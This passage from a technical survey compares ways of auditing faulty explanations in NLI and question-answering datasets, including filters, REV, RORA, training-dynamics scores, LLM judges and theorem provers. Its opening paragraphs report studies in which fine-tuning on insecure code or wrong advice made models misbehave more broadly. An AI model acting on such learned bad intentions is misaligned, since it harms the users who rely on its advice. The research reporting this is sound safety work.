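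A control experiment suggests that the stated reason for an answer matters. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class, training on the same code did not produce the wider misbehaviour. The model apparently learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions as well as from the faulty code.

Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they mixed wrong answers with correct ones, the share of wrong answers needed to produce misbehaviour was between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misbehaviour.

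Ordinary errors in human-written explanations are unlikely to cause such misbehaviour. A false remark about why a man is touching a truck harms nobody and implies no bad intention. The estimated error rate of e-SNLI is also below the lowest share of bad data at which Wang and colleagues saw misbehaviour. CoS-E's error rate is far higher, but most of its faulty explanations are filler rather than bad advice.

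Faulty explanations are riskier in alignment data because they describe what makes a response good, even when that response is harmful, such as a plan for a burglary. Nobody appears to have tested whether explanations that praise harmful responses make a model misbehave more widely when the recorded preferences are otherwise sound.

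## Which errors do simple checks and information scores catch?

Simple text filters find repeated filler and copied sentences with almost no compute, but they miss most other faults. A classifier that guesses the label from the explanation can flag explanations that argue for the wrong label. Scores that measure how much an explanation helps a model can distinguish datasets of informative explanations from datasets of empty ones, at least when both datasets explain the same questions. None of these methods tests whether an explanation is true.

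### Counting duplicates

The easiest check is to count how many different examples share the same explanation. In CoS-E, an auditor who read only the most frequent explanations would find "rivers flow trough valleys" straight away. In the development set, 118 of its 119 copies are wrong for their question, so deleting all of them would have a precision of 99%. But the recall would be only 11%, because 1,080 explanations in that set add no background knowledge.

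Counting other repeated sentences would raise the recall. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) estimates that about 20% of explanations in the later version of CoS-E come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to their questions. The three kinds of filler that Wiegreffe and Marasović counted make up only 11%. Some filler also varies slightly from copy to copy, so the count should group near-identical sentences.

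A frequent explanation can still be good. "A woman is a person" is a sound reason for any entailment pair that replaces "woman" with "person", and e-SNLI has many such pairs. An auditor therefore has to read a repeated explanation alongside a few of its examples before deleting it.

### Length and overlap rules

A minimum length keeps out blank and one-word submissions but catches little else. For example, it can't reject "this word is the most relevant", which gives no reason, without also rejecting "A violin is an instrument", which gives a reason but is one word shorter.

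Average explanation length may be more useful as a warning about a whole dataset. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 9 tokens (words or word-pieces) for the later version of CoS-E and 16 for the first version, which Hase and colleagues consider better.

Overlap rules flag explanations that copy the input. e-SNLI's web form rejected an explanation that was a copy of the premise or hypothesis, but accepted one that added a few words to the copy. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) removed these longer copies from the training data for *NILE*, an NLI system trained on e-SNLI, by dropping every example whose explanation contained the whole premise or hypothesis, ignoring capitalization. The rule removed roughly 17,000 of the 549,367 training examples, or 3%, leaving about 532,000.

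Kumar and Talukdar do not report how many of the 17,000 were faulty, but the logical check by Valentino and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on the rule's recall. Valentino and colleagues classed 31.37% of their entailment sample as valid but redundant, mostly because the explanation repeats the conclusion. That share would come to about 57,000 training explanations. The rule could have caught at most 30% of the redundant explanations, or just under half if the true share is at the low end of the confidence interval.

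Small changes in wording can get a bad explanation past the rule. The invented vacuous explanation "The man is touching a truck because the premise shows that he is" passes because the hypothesis begins with "A man", not "The man". The rule also removes some good explanations. "A woman is a person, so a person is in the park" contains the whole hypothesis "A person is in the park", but it also supplies the missing fact that a woman is a person.

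### e-SNLI's template filter

The template filter inserts each example's sentences into the 56 patterns that Camburu and colleagues listed, such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" and the bare hypothesis. It flags an explanation if fewer than 10 single-character changes (an edit distance below 10) would turn it into one of the results. Workers rewrote the flagged explanations, which made up 11% of the total.

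The truck explanation shows how narrow this limit is. Filling in the first pattern gives "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck implies A man is touching a truck", which has 83 characters. The worker's version, "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it", has 60, so the edit distance is at least 23. The explanation follows the pattern closely, but leaving out "in an orange vest" was enough for it to pass.

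The same limit is too high for short sentences. Suppose the premise is "A dog runs in the yard" and the hypothesis is "A dog is outside". The explanation "A yard is outside" gives the missing fact, but the filter flags it because it is only four edits away from the hypothesis. Dividing the edit distance by the length of the text would reduce both problems.

Nobody seems to have measured the precision or recall of this filter. The nearest evidence comes from *e-ViL*, which used a keyword filter to find terms such as "synonym" in explanations that had been paired with photos. The filter removed 4.6% of the examples. All the removed explanations in the hand-checked sample were bad, but there were only 20 to 25 of them, so the true precision could be as low as about 85%. At that stage 31.3% of the explanations were bad, so the recall was about 15%. The filter may also be less precise on a dataset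 of sentence pairs, where a good explanation may mention synonyms, than on photos, where such terms are an unusually clear sign of a fault.

A filter can also find risky examples without using the explanation. *e-ViL* dropped pairs whose premise and hypothesis had a ROUGE-1 score above 0.57. ROUGE-1 measures shared words, and its most common form is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both sentences. The sentences in the truck pair have 11 and 6 words and share 4, counting "a" twice, so the pair scores 8/17, or 0.47, and the filter keeps it. The filter reduced the share of bad entailment explanations by 4.2%.

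### Guessing the label from the explanation

Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on explanations alone, and it predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the test pairs. This suggests a way to look for explanations that contradict their labels. An auditor can split the dataset into five parts, train the classifier on four, and have it predict labels for the fifth, repeating this until every explanation has a prediction. A person should then read the explanations for which the classifier confidently predicts a different label from the one in the dataset, such as "neutral" instead of "entailment".

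If the classifier is wrong as often on the training data as on the test data, it will disagree with about 17,400 training labels. No published check shows how many of these disagreements are real label contradictions.

Some flagged explanations will be false alarms, because one explanation can fit two labels. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person". It explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park". A classifier that has mostly seen the explanation with entailment will flag it in the second case, although nothing is wrong with it. For the contradiction, a worker could have written that the park cannot be without people if a woman is there, which reveals the label. The test therefore favours explanations that leak the label over equally good ones that don't.

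False statements usually pass these checks. "A person is a woman" is false as a general claim, but it has the same form as the true sentence "A woman is a person," so a classifier probably treats the two alike. Kumar and Talukdar note that explanations convey ideas through both content and form, and that a model can do well using form alone. They therefore trained their system to score an example's own explanation above random explanations of other examples with the same label. An auditor could use the same comparison to look for irrelevant explanations, since form doesn't distinguish explanations with the same label, but Kumar and Talukdar did not test it for this purpose.

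Hase and colleagues trained T5 to predict answers and checked whether it could do so from the explanation alone. It succeeded for about 97% of human explanations in e-SNLI and 85% in the first version of CoS-E. To compare the model's guesses with people's, three of the researchers then tried the same task on 600 items, some with explanations written by humans and some by a model.

| | Person recovered the answer | Person did not |
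|---|---|---|
| T5 recovered the answer | 341 | 45 |
| T5 did not | 87 | 127 |

In 87 of the 214 cases where T5 failed (41%), a person could still tell which answer the explanation supported. An audit that relied on the model's failures would raise many false alarms. Looking only at confident disagreements should help, but Hase and colleagues found that T5's probabilities did not reliably measure confidence without a correction.

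People also slightly favour explanations that leak the answer. On e-SNLI, crowdworkers gave these an average rating of 3.21 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.02 for the others. Agreement with human ratings therefore doesn't prove that a score measures the quality of the reasoning.

### TREU: does the explanation help a model answer?

A different approach is to judge explanations by how much they improve a model's accuracy. Yao and colleagues proposed a score called TREU, which requires two trained models. One learns from questions alone and the other from questions with explanations. If *A*(train, test) is accuracy for a given kind of training and test input, then

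TREU = [*A*(with, with) − *A*(without, without)] + [*A*(without, with) − *A*(without, without)]

The first difference is the gain when the model has explanations in both training and testing. The second is the gain when a model that has never seen explanations receives them only in the test. For ECQA, the calculation with T5 is

(0.989 − 0.572) + (0.746 − 0.572) = 0.417 + 0.174 = 0.591

| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations only in the test | Explanations in training and test | TREU |
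|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% | 0.591 |
| CoS-E, later version | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% | 0.197 |
| CoS-E, first version | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 0.133 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% | −0.157 |

The score ranked the datasets in the same order with BART, and Yao and colleagues consider this consistency a strength of the score. They also conclude that CoS-E's explanations are useful to models despite their poor reputation.

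The order is consistent but partly wrong. Raters in the study by Narang and colleagues rejected 84% of CoS-E's explanations and only 22% of e-SNLI's, yet TREU places CoS-E well above e-SNLI. One reason is that TREU depends on how much accuracy on a task can improve. Neither difference can exceed 1 minus the accuracy without explanations, so even perfect e-SNLI explanations could score at most 2 × (1 − 0.907) = 0.186, which is less than the later version of CoS-E scored.

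The results for e-SNLI's three labels also conflict with the hand grading. With T5, entailment explanations scored 0.13, contradiction explanations 0.094 and neutral explanations −0.483. Camburu and colleagues found the opposite order, with entailment explanations wrong most often and neutral ones least often. Yao and colleagues suspect that a model that has not learned from explanations handles negations poorly, and neutral explanations often contain phrases like "does not imply". If they are right, neutral explanations score low because of the model's weakness rather than errors in the text.

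TREU also depends on the details of the set-up. Sun and colleagues trained T5 on the same two commonsense datasets with a different input format and with ECQA's sentences shuffled. Putting their accuracies into the formula gives 0.376 for ECQA and 0.106 for CoS-E, instead of 0.591 and 0.197. ECQA still scores higher, but the scores mean little by themselves.

Leakage is a more basic problem. Jiang and colleagues, who built RORA, tested an older score similar to the first half of TREU. On yes-or-no questions, adding the human explanation raised accuracy by 0.138, while adding only a sentence that states the answer raised it by 0.406. A dataset could therefore improve its score by replacing every explanation with the label.

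Hase and colleagues tried to correct for this with a score called LAS, which averages the gain in accuracy from explanations that give away the answer and the gain from those that do not. This prevents the larger group from dominating, but in e-SNLI it gives half the weight to the 3% of explanations from which T5 cannot recover the label. If every explanation gives away the answer, the second group is empty and the score is undefined.

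### REV: what does it add to a restatement?

TREU gives one number for a dataset, so it cannot show which explanations are bad. *REV* introduced a score for individual explanations. It first turns the question *x* and label *y* into a vacuous statement *b*. For example, the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator" become "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model learns to predict the label from *b* alone, and another from *b* together with the explanation *r*. The score is

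REV = log P(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log P(*y* | *b*)

A positive score means that the explanation makes the label more probable than the restatement does. A score of zero means the explanation adds nothing, and a negative score suggests that it does not support the label.

Suppose the first model gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.60 (the probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural). With the explanation "Cold air in a refrigerator slows decay", the second model gives 0.90, so REV is log(0.90/0.60) = 0.41. An explanation that only repeats the restatement leaves the probability at 0.60 and scores 0. If the explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" lowers it to 0.45, the score is −0.29. But the false explanation "Hot air in a refrigerator slows decay" could also raise the probability to 0.90, and so score the same as the true one.

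Human-written explanations scored an average of 0.794 on ECQA, 0.242 on CoS-E and 0.075 on e-SNLI. With natural logarithms, this means that the explanations typically made the label about 2.2 times as probable on ECQA, 1.3 times on CoS-E and 1.1 times on e-SNLI. On CoS-E, explanations from a T5 model that was given the right answer averaged 0.405, higher than the human-written ones.

*REV* attributes e-SNLI's low score to explanations that follow templates, but the method itself may be the cause. For NLI, the vacuous statement is a paraphrase of "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" or its equivalent for another label, so it practically states the label. If the first model is already 95% sure of the label, even a perfect explanation can score at most log(1/0.95), or 0.05. Jiang and colleagues raise a general version of this objection. REV and TREU both score CoS-E above e-SNLI, but neither score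 is suitable for comparing datasets with different tasks.

Within one dataset, REV detects irrelevant text. For 250 ECQA answers, researchers looked up sentences that contain the answer but were not written for the question. These sentences had an average REV score of 0.26, compared with 1.14 for the human explanations. For a question about how dogs communicate, where the answer is "bark", the sentence "Bark is covering" scored −4.37. One CoS-E question asks what friends might do plenty of when they get together to watch a film, and the answer is "have fun". Its explanation, "when the working day is done", scored −0.27.

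In the same test, the score missed a clear error. For a question about where to put a car near a house, the looked-up sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as high as the 0.48 for the human explanation. *REV* acknowledges that the score does not consider factual accuracy.

On 250 explanations written by GPT-3, a positive REV score agreed 80% of the time with people's judgment of whether the explanation supported the label. That figure is hard to interpret because people probably accepted most of these explanations. If so, a check that approved every explanation would also agree with them often.

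### RORA: discounting leakage

RORA tries to measure what an explanation contributes apart from any words that give away the label. It has three steps.

1. **Find the leaking words.** A small, simple classifier learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. A method called integrated gradients estimates how much each word contributed to its predictions, and RORA marks words with a high average contribution. A small model is useful here because it tends to rely on giveaways and not on reasoning.
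2. **Rewrite them.** A T5 model fills in the marked words again, once for each possible label. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False", while the question and the recorded label stay the same.
3. **Train a model to ignore them.** Another model learns to predict the recorded label from all versions at once. Its training loss includes a penalty for relying on features that work in one version but not in another.

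A separate model learns to answer from the question alone. With *P*\* as the probability from the model trained in step 3, the score is

RORA = average of [log *P*\*(*y* | *x*, *r*) − log *P*(*y* | *x*)]

Jiang and colleagues tested RORA and REV on ECQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. They added artificial explanations that leak the answer.

| Explanation | RORA, StrategyQA | REV, StrategyQA | RORA, ECQA questions | REV, ECQA questions |
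|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.115 | −0.038 | 1.30 | 0.284 |
| Human-written, plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | 1.33 | 0.271 |
| Restated question and answer | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.325 | 0.013 |
| Only the answer | 0.038 | 0.147 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Human-written, from CoS-E | – | – | 0.398 | 0.128 |

RORA's score barely changes when the answer is added to a good explanation, and it is low for the empty explanations on both ECQA and StrategyQA. REV does the same on ECQA but fails on StrategyQA, where it scores the bare answer far above the human explanation. StrategyQA has the same two labels for every question, so a word like "True" always reveals the label. e-SNLI is similar, with the same three labels for every example.

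CoS-E scores 0.398, only slightly above the 0.325 for a restatement. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that 88% of the explanations in its development set add no background knowledge.

Jiang and colleagues also found that REV gives a high score, 0.436, to an "explanation" that only repeats the question. REV's models don't receive the question itself, so repeating it adds information. RORA avoids this problem because both of its final models receive the question.

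RORA takes the most work of these methods because it requires training four models and tuning their settings. If the penalty in step 3 is too strong, the model stops using the explanation and all scores fall towards zero. RORA's scores for single explanations also agree only modestly with human judgments. On StrategyQA, the correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV, so RORA accounts for only about 13% of the variation in those judgments. The annotators were told not to judge factual accuracy, and RORA does not measure it either.

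The paper reports no results for e-SNLI, and the method may not suit it. In the e-SNLI explanation "Child does not imply daughter", the words "does not imply" reveal the label, but they are also part of the argument, so a model that learns to ignore them loses part of the reason.

### Which check finds which fault?

In the table, M marks answers based on a measurement and A marks answers based only on argument. TREU is not in the table because it cannot flag individual explanations. The measurements for REV and RORA compare averages, so they do not give the precision or recall of a filter based on either score.

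| Fault | Duplicate count | Overlap and template rules | Label from explanation | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) |
| Label contradiction | No (A) | No (A) | Sometimes (A) | Sometimes (M) | Sometimes (A) |
| Irrelevance | If repeated (M) | No (A) | Sometimes (A) | Yes (M) | Probably (A) |
| Vacuity | If repeated (M) | If copied closely (A) | No (A) | On ECQA, but not on StrategyQA (M) | Yes (M) |
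| Missing step | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) |
| Invalid inference | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) |
| Leakage | No (A) | No (A) | Yes (M) | No, and it can raise the score (M) | No, but it barely affects the score (M) |

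## How well do language models and theorem provers find errors?

In the best available test, GPT-4's list of the 100 most suspicious labels contained 46 of the 129 errors. The best method based on scores from a model's training found about half as many, and human judgments did slightly better than GPT-4. Theorem provers, programs that check formal proofs, can show that a conclusion follows from an explanation. But they depend on a correct translation into logic, and they don't check whether the premises are true.

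### Scores from training dynamics

Training dynamics are records of how a model's prediction for each example changes during training. A wrong label usually conflicts with what the model learns from similar examples, so the model tends to learn it late or not at all. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) introduced two scores based on this. If *p*ₑ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label after pass *e* through the data, and there are *E* passes, then

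confidence = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_E) / *E*

variability = standard deviation of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_E

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of the correct label "entailment" for the truck pair rises over five passes from 0.40 to 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The pair's confidence is then 0.73 and its variability 0.20. If the recorded label were "contradiction", the probabilities of that label might be 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, for a confidence of 0.17 and a variability of 0.07. An auditor would read the examples with the lowest confidence first.

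A related method, confident learning, flags a label when a model trained on other examples confidently predicts a different one. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compares the two approaches on Russian texts. Both use models trained on data that may contain the errors they are meant to find, and *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) warns that these errors can bias the results.

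That bias would be serious for explanations. Suppose an auditor trained a model to write CoS-E's explanations and looked for errors using the average probability it gave to each word. CoS-E has hundreds of copies of "rivers flow trough valleys", so after "rivers" the model would predict the rest almost perfectly. The auditor would mistake this filler for well-learned text and suspect unusual but sound explanations.

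### Ranking the labels in VariErr

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used VariErr to compare error detectors. Each detector ranked the 878 item-label pairs, with the most likely errors first. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still supported it in the second round, which was true of 129 labels.

The main measure is average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each error in the ranking. If the only two errors are ranked first and fourth, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 75%. On VariErr, a random ranking scores about 15%, the share of labels that are errors.

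For the training-dynamics scores, the researchers trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, on all the first-round labels. They also tested Metadata Archaeology, which compares a label's series of probabilities with those of 20 similar labels already known to be right or wrong. None of these methods used the explanations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received every explanation for an item and estimated the probability that each one made sense for its label. A label's score was the average of these probabilities across its explanations.

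The human heuristics used either how many annotators chose a label or how many approvals its explanations received from the other annotators. The last column of the table gives the results when the researchers first sorted labels by how many of VariErr's four annotators had chosen them, then used each method to break ties.

| Method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision as a tie-breaker |
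|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 | – |
| Metadata Archaeology | 17.7% | 18 | 44.2% |
| Variability in training | 22.3% | 23 | 50.0% |
| Confidence in training | 22.8% | 24 | 50.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6% | 21 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4 | 31.3% | 46 | 47.4% |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 32.5% | 35 | 49.8% |
| Number of VariErr annotators who chose the label | 40.8% | 42 | 40.8% |
| Peers' approvals, average per explanation | 42.2% | 46 | 47.8% |
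| Peers' approvals, total | 46.5% | 47 | 47.8% |

GPT-4 matched the peers in the top 100 but ranked the remaining errors less well. It may have outperformed the training scores because it read the explanations, not because it judged the labels better. But GPT-3.5 also read the explanations and did little better than chance.

Counting annotators does well partly because of how errors are defined. A label is an error only if everyone who wrote an explanation for it changes their mind, which is less likely when there are more writers. Writers in VariErr withdrew 11.4% of their explanations on average. If each writer did so independently at that rate, 11.4% of labels with one writer would be errors, compared with 1.3% of those with two. Counting total approvals has the same advantage, because a label with more explanations can collect more approvals.

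Breaking ties by confidence during training gave the best result, 50.4%. This combination takes little extra work if several people have labelled each example, but it would not help with e-SNLI's training data, where each pair has only one explanation.

The methods also differed in their false alarms. Among the top 100 labels from either GPT model or any human heuristic, at most 11 were the only valid label for their item, compared with 18 to 30 for the training-based methods. The rest were errors or belonged to items with several valid labels. Deleting GPT-4's top 100 would therefore remove mostly errors and defensible minority readings, while deleting a training-based method's top 100 would also remove many ordinary correct labels.

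A perfect detector of faulty reasoning would not score 100% on this test, because withdrawals depended mostly on the annotator, as Chew and colleagues found, and the detectors had no information about which annotator had written each explanation.

### EVADE: language models in place of annotators

GPT-4 has long been out of date, but nobody appears to have published VariErr results for the leading models of 2026. The closest newer test is *EVADE*, from November 2025, which used four open models from 2024: Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen with 7 and 72 billion.

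The method copies VariErr's two rounds. In the first round, a model writes every distinct explanation it can find for each possible label of an item. It may skip a label that has no reasonable explanation, but the models explained all three labels for nearly every item, whereas VariErr's annotators together explained an average of 1.76 per item. In the second, each model scores its own explanations from 0 to 1. A label counts as an error if all its explanations score below a threshold.

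The researchers showed each model explanations in three ways: one at a time, all of its own together, and all four models' together. The models gave average scores between 0.71 and 0.85 when shown one explanation at a time. All of them gave lower scores when shown the competing arguments.

The models accepted most of the labels that VariErr's annotators still supported. This is a weak form of agreement, since a model that accepts every label will accept all the valid ones. With no threshold, precision was about 50%, the same as the share of all 1,500 possible labels that the annotators supported (749).

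Finding the annotators' errors was harder. The best of the 12 combinations of model and set-up was the larger Llama shown all the explanations. Its average precision was 26.8%, and 31 of the 100 labels it ranked as most likely to be wrong were errors. No other combination beat the 22.8% from ranking labels by confidence during training, and four that used the smaller models did worse than random ranking. Picking the best of 12 results makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

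In *EVADE*, each model judged explanations that it or the other models had written, whereas GPT-4 judged the annotators' explanations, so these scores don't show that newer models are worse judges than GPT-4. In the newspaper example, an annotator justified "entailment" with "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." A model could write a better argument for the same label and then approve that argument. The method therefore identifies labels that a model can't justify, without checking the human-written explanations.

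The researchers also tested whether removing errors improves training. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, to predict how 100 crowdworkers had divided their votes among the three labels. In the table, a higher F1 score means better prediction of the labels, and a lower divergence means the predicted vote shares were closer to the crowdworkers'. The larger Llama model, given all the explanations together, made the judgments used in the third and fourth rows.

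| Training labels | BERT, F1 | BERT, divergence | RoBERTa, F1 | RoBERTa, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round VariErr labels | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Annotators' errors removed | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Llama's errors removed | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Llama's own approved labels | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

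*EVADE* concludes that removing the errors that models find helps more than removing those that people find. This is true for F1, and all 12 combinations scored higher than the full set of VariErr labels with both BERT and RoBERTa. But divergence got worse in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The study also has no control in which the same number of labels is removed at random.

The comparison with human-found errors measures agreement with crowdworkers, so it also doesn't show who was right. Many crowdworkers may have chosen a label that a trained annotator later withdrew for a good reason. The result in the fourth row is more impressive, since training BERT on Llama's own labels brought it as close to the crowd's votes as training on real votes did. This is evidence about labels rather than explanations, because BERT and RoBERTa did not learn from any explanations.

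### Language-model judges on other tasks

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four language models, with four prompts each, to find wrong labels in data on whether a text is consistent with a source. They averaged the 16 sets of probabilities to get a label and a level of confidence for each text. Two of the researchers then checked every case where this label differed from the recorded one, without knowing which was which.

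A model's disagreement with a label was, on its own, a poor sign of an error. The models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels in the four datasets, and the share of these disagreements that were real errors ranged from 28% to 62%. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of their disagreements were real errors. Deleting or reversing the labels that the models most confidently rejected improved a trained model by up to 4%, while doing the same to randomly chosen labels brought no such gain.

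Reasons seem to be harder to judge when their faults are subtle. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), the judge, an open Google model called Gemma-4-31B-it, rejected almost all of the explanations that people or models had written to look relevant but not work. These would correspond to the irrelevant explanations in a dataset like CoS-E, although ordinary filler isn't written to look relevant.

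Results were weaker in law. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had models judge whether passages taken from court documents justified the outcome. Most models showed only fair agreement with a legal expert (kappa of 0.2 to 0.4), and the sample of 30 documents was too small for a reliable estimate.

Judges can also report too many faults. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), GPT-4o marked 258 errors in a set of summaries, while two groups of people marked 176 and 154 in the same set. GPT-4o's reasons were often nonsensical. An auditor who deletes everything such a judge flags will also delete many sound explanations.

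### Checking an explanation with a theorem prover

Valentino and colleagues translated explanations into logic by hand. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) automated this with a system called Explanation-Refiner. A language model translates and rewrites the explanations, and the theorem prover Isabelle checks the logic.

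1. **Translate.** The language model turns each sentence of the explanation into an axiom, a statement that the prover takes as true. It turns the premise into an assumption and the hypothesis into the statement to prove.
2. **Fix the notation.** Isabelle reports errors such as missing brackets, and the language model corrects them in up to three rounds.
3. **Plan a proof.** The language model outlines an argument in plain English, notes which sentences it needs, and writes the formal steps.
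4. **Check it.** Isabelle tests the steps. If all of them succeed, the explanation is logically valid.
5. **Repair it.** If a step fails, the language model receives that step, the error message and the sentences involved. It rewrites the explanation, drops sentences that the proof does not need, and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

For the violin example, the premise is "A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background", the hypothesis is "A woman is playing an instrument", and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument." Leaving out the smile and the background, the translation is:

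- assumption: *x* is a woman, *y* is a violin, and *e* is an event of playing in which *x* plays *y*
- axiom: for every *z*, if *z* is a violin, then *z* is an instrument
- to prove: there is a woman, an instrument, and an event in which the woman plays the instrument

Isabelle first uses the assumption to show that *x* is a woman who plays *y* and that *y* is a violin. It then applies the axiom to *y* to show that *y* is an instrument. Now *x*, *y* and *e* meet every condition in the statement to prove, so the proof is complete.

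Suppose the worker had written "A violin has four strings" instead. The first step would still succeed, but the second would fail because nothing connects violins with instruments. Given the failed step, the language model could add "A violin is an instrument", and the next proof would succeed. The system would then delete the sentence about strings because the proof doesn't use it, so the repaired explanation would contain nothing that the worker wrote.

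### How many explanations pass?

In 2025, Quan and colleagues released an improved system, Faithful-Refiner. Before translating a sentence, the language model identifies its grammatical parts, such as subject and object. It also checks words like "all" and "some" against its world knowledge. If the prover finds no proof on its own, the language model lists the logical relations in the explanation and uses them to plan one.

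Both studies used 100 human-written explanations from each of three datasets. The table gives the best results, from GPT-4 in 2024 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, in 2025. The second column gives the share of explanations that Valentino and colleagues found valid when they checked samples chosen in the same way by hand.

| Dataset | Valid by hand | 2024, before repair | 2024, after repair | 2025, before repair | 2025, after repair |
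|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 63% | 36% | 84% | 41% | 95% |
| QASC | 25% | 12% | 55% | 17% | 90% |
| WorldTree | 39% | 2% | 37% | 7% | 73% |

Much of the improvement comes from the new method, not just the newer model. When both systems used GPT-4o, the new method raised the share of explanations that were valid after repair from 71% to 89% on e-SNLI, from 26% to 79% on QASC and from 13% to 56% on WorldTree.

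The figures before repair are poor estimates of how many human explanations are invalid, because people found far more of the explanations valid than the provers did. The gap is widest for WorldTree. Its explanations have up to 16 sentences, and a mistake in translating any one of them can block a proof.

The hand-checked error rates also put a rough upper limit on the system's precision, the share of flagged explanations that are actually faulty. In 2025 it failed to verify 59% of e-SNLI explanations before repair. If about 37% are invalid and the system flagged all of those, its precision would be 37/59, or 63%. Camburu and colleagues used a looser standard and found an error rate of about 20% for entailment. By that standard, at most about a third of the flagged explanations would be faulty.

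One of the published repairs shows how strict the standard is. The premise describes a woman looking at a photo album, and the hypothesis is that there is a lady with a book. The worker wrote, "The lady is looking through a photo album which is a type of book." Most readers would accept this, but it took two rounds to get a version that passed. The final text adds that a woman can be called a lady, and that a woman looking at a photo album is "with a book". A dataset of such explanations would be more complete but more tedious, and nobody appears to have tested whether a model learns more from it.

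### When the translation is wrong

In another published repair, the premise is that a bartender dressed in black is making a drink, and the hypothesis is "A person in black". The worker explained, "A bartender, who is a person, is wearing black." The language model translated this as a claim that *some* bartender is a person wearing black, which need not apply to the bartender in the premise. The system marked the explanation invalid and rewrote it, although the worker's meaning was clear.

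The second attempt failed because it used "wearing" where the premise had "dressed", and the logic treated these as unrelated terms. The final version passed after the language model replaced "wearing" with "dressed in". Neither change corrected a mistake in the worker's reasoning.

Better translation makes a large difference. Llama2-70b, an older open model, successfully refined 7% of e-SNLI explanations when it did both the translating and the rewriting. When Quan and colleagues gave the translating to GPT-4 and left the rewriting to Llama, the share rose to 65%.

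The 2025 study measured translation quality by turning the logic back into English and comparing the result with the original sentence. On a scale where 1 means the same, average similarity rose from 0.67 to 0.79 on e-SNLI and from 0.42 to 0.60 on WorldTree. But this measure compares overall meaning, so the score may barely change when "all" becomes "some", even though that change is enough to invalidate a proof.

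Quan and colleagues therefore also checked samples of 100 translations by hand. Depending on the dataset and model, 6% to 31% had a wrong quantifier, such as "all" for "some", and 9% to 44% had a faulty variable. These figures appear under the older system's name in the paper's table, but they are the baseline for tests that remove parts of the newer system, so they probably describe the newer one.

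Wrong translations can also make proofs easier. An axiom that wrongly says "all" lets the prover derive more than a correct one that says "some". Removing the check on quantifiers raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 95% to 96% on e-SNLI and from 90% to 93% on QASC, but quantifier errors also rose, from 10% to 16% on e-SNLI and from 25% to 35% on QASC. A higher success rate therefore doesn't prove that a system is better.

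The reference translations used to test models are also unreliable. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) checked 275 items from one dataset of sentences paired with logic and 100 from another, and found annotation errors in about 42% of each. Correcting these errors raised the measured accuracy of leading language models by 11 to 23 percentage points, so earlier tests had marked some correct translations as wrong.

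Research on mathematical proofs offers three checks that auditors could adapt, though nobody appears to have tried them on human-written explanations in NLI:

- *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) generates statements that should or should not follow from a sentence, then tests whether the formal version has the same consequences. "Any given bartender is a person" should follow from the worker's explanation, and it does not follow from the faulty translation.
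- *FaithformBench* (2026) has a prover attempt both a statement and its negation. The verdict is "proved", "refuted" or, if neither attempt succeeds, "inconclusive", so a failed proof does not count as a refutation. For an entailment pair, a proof of the negation would be a strong sign that the explanation contradicts its label.
- *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that automatic search looks for any proof, which may not follow the written argument. A simple test would be to repeat the proof without the explanation. If a man in a red hat is smoking, the prover needs no help to conclude that a man is smoking, so a successful proof is no evidence that the explanation gave a reason.

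### Valid proofs from false premises

A prover accepts every axiom it receives, even a false one. In the violin example, Isabelle would also complete the proof with the explanation "Everything that a woman plays is an instrument", which is false because women also play chess.

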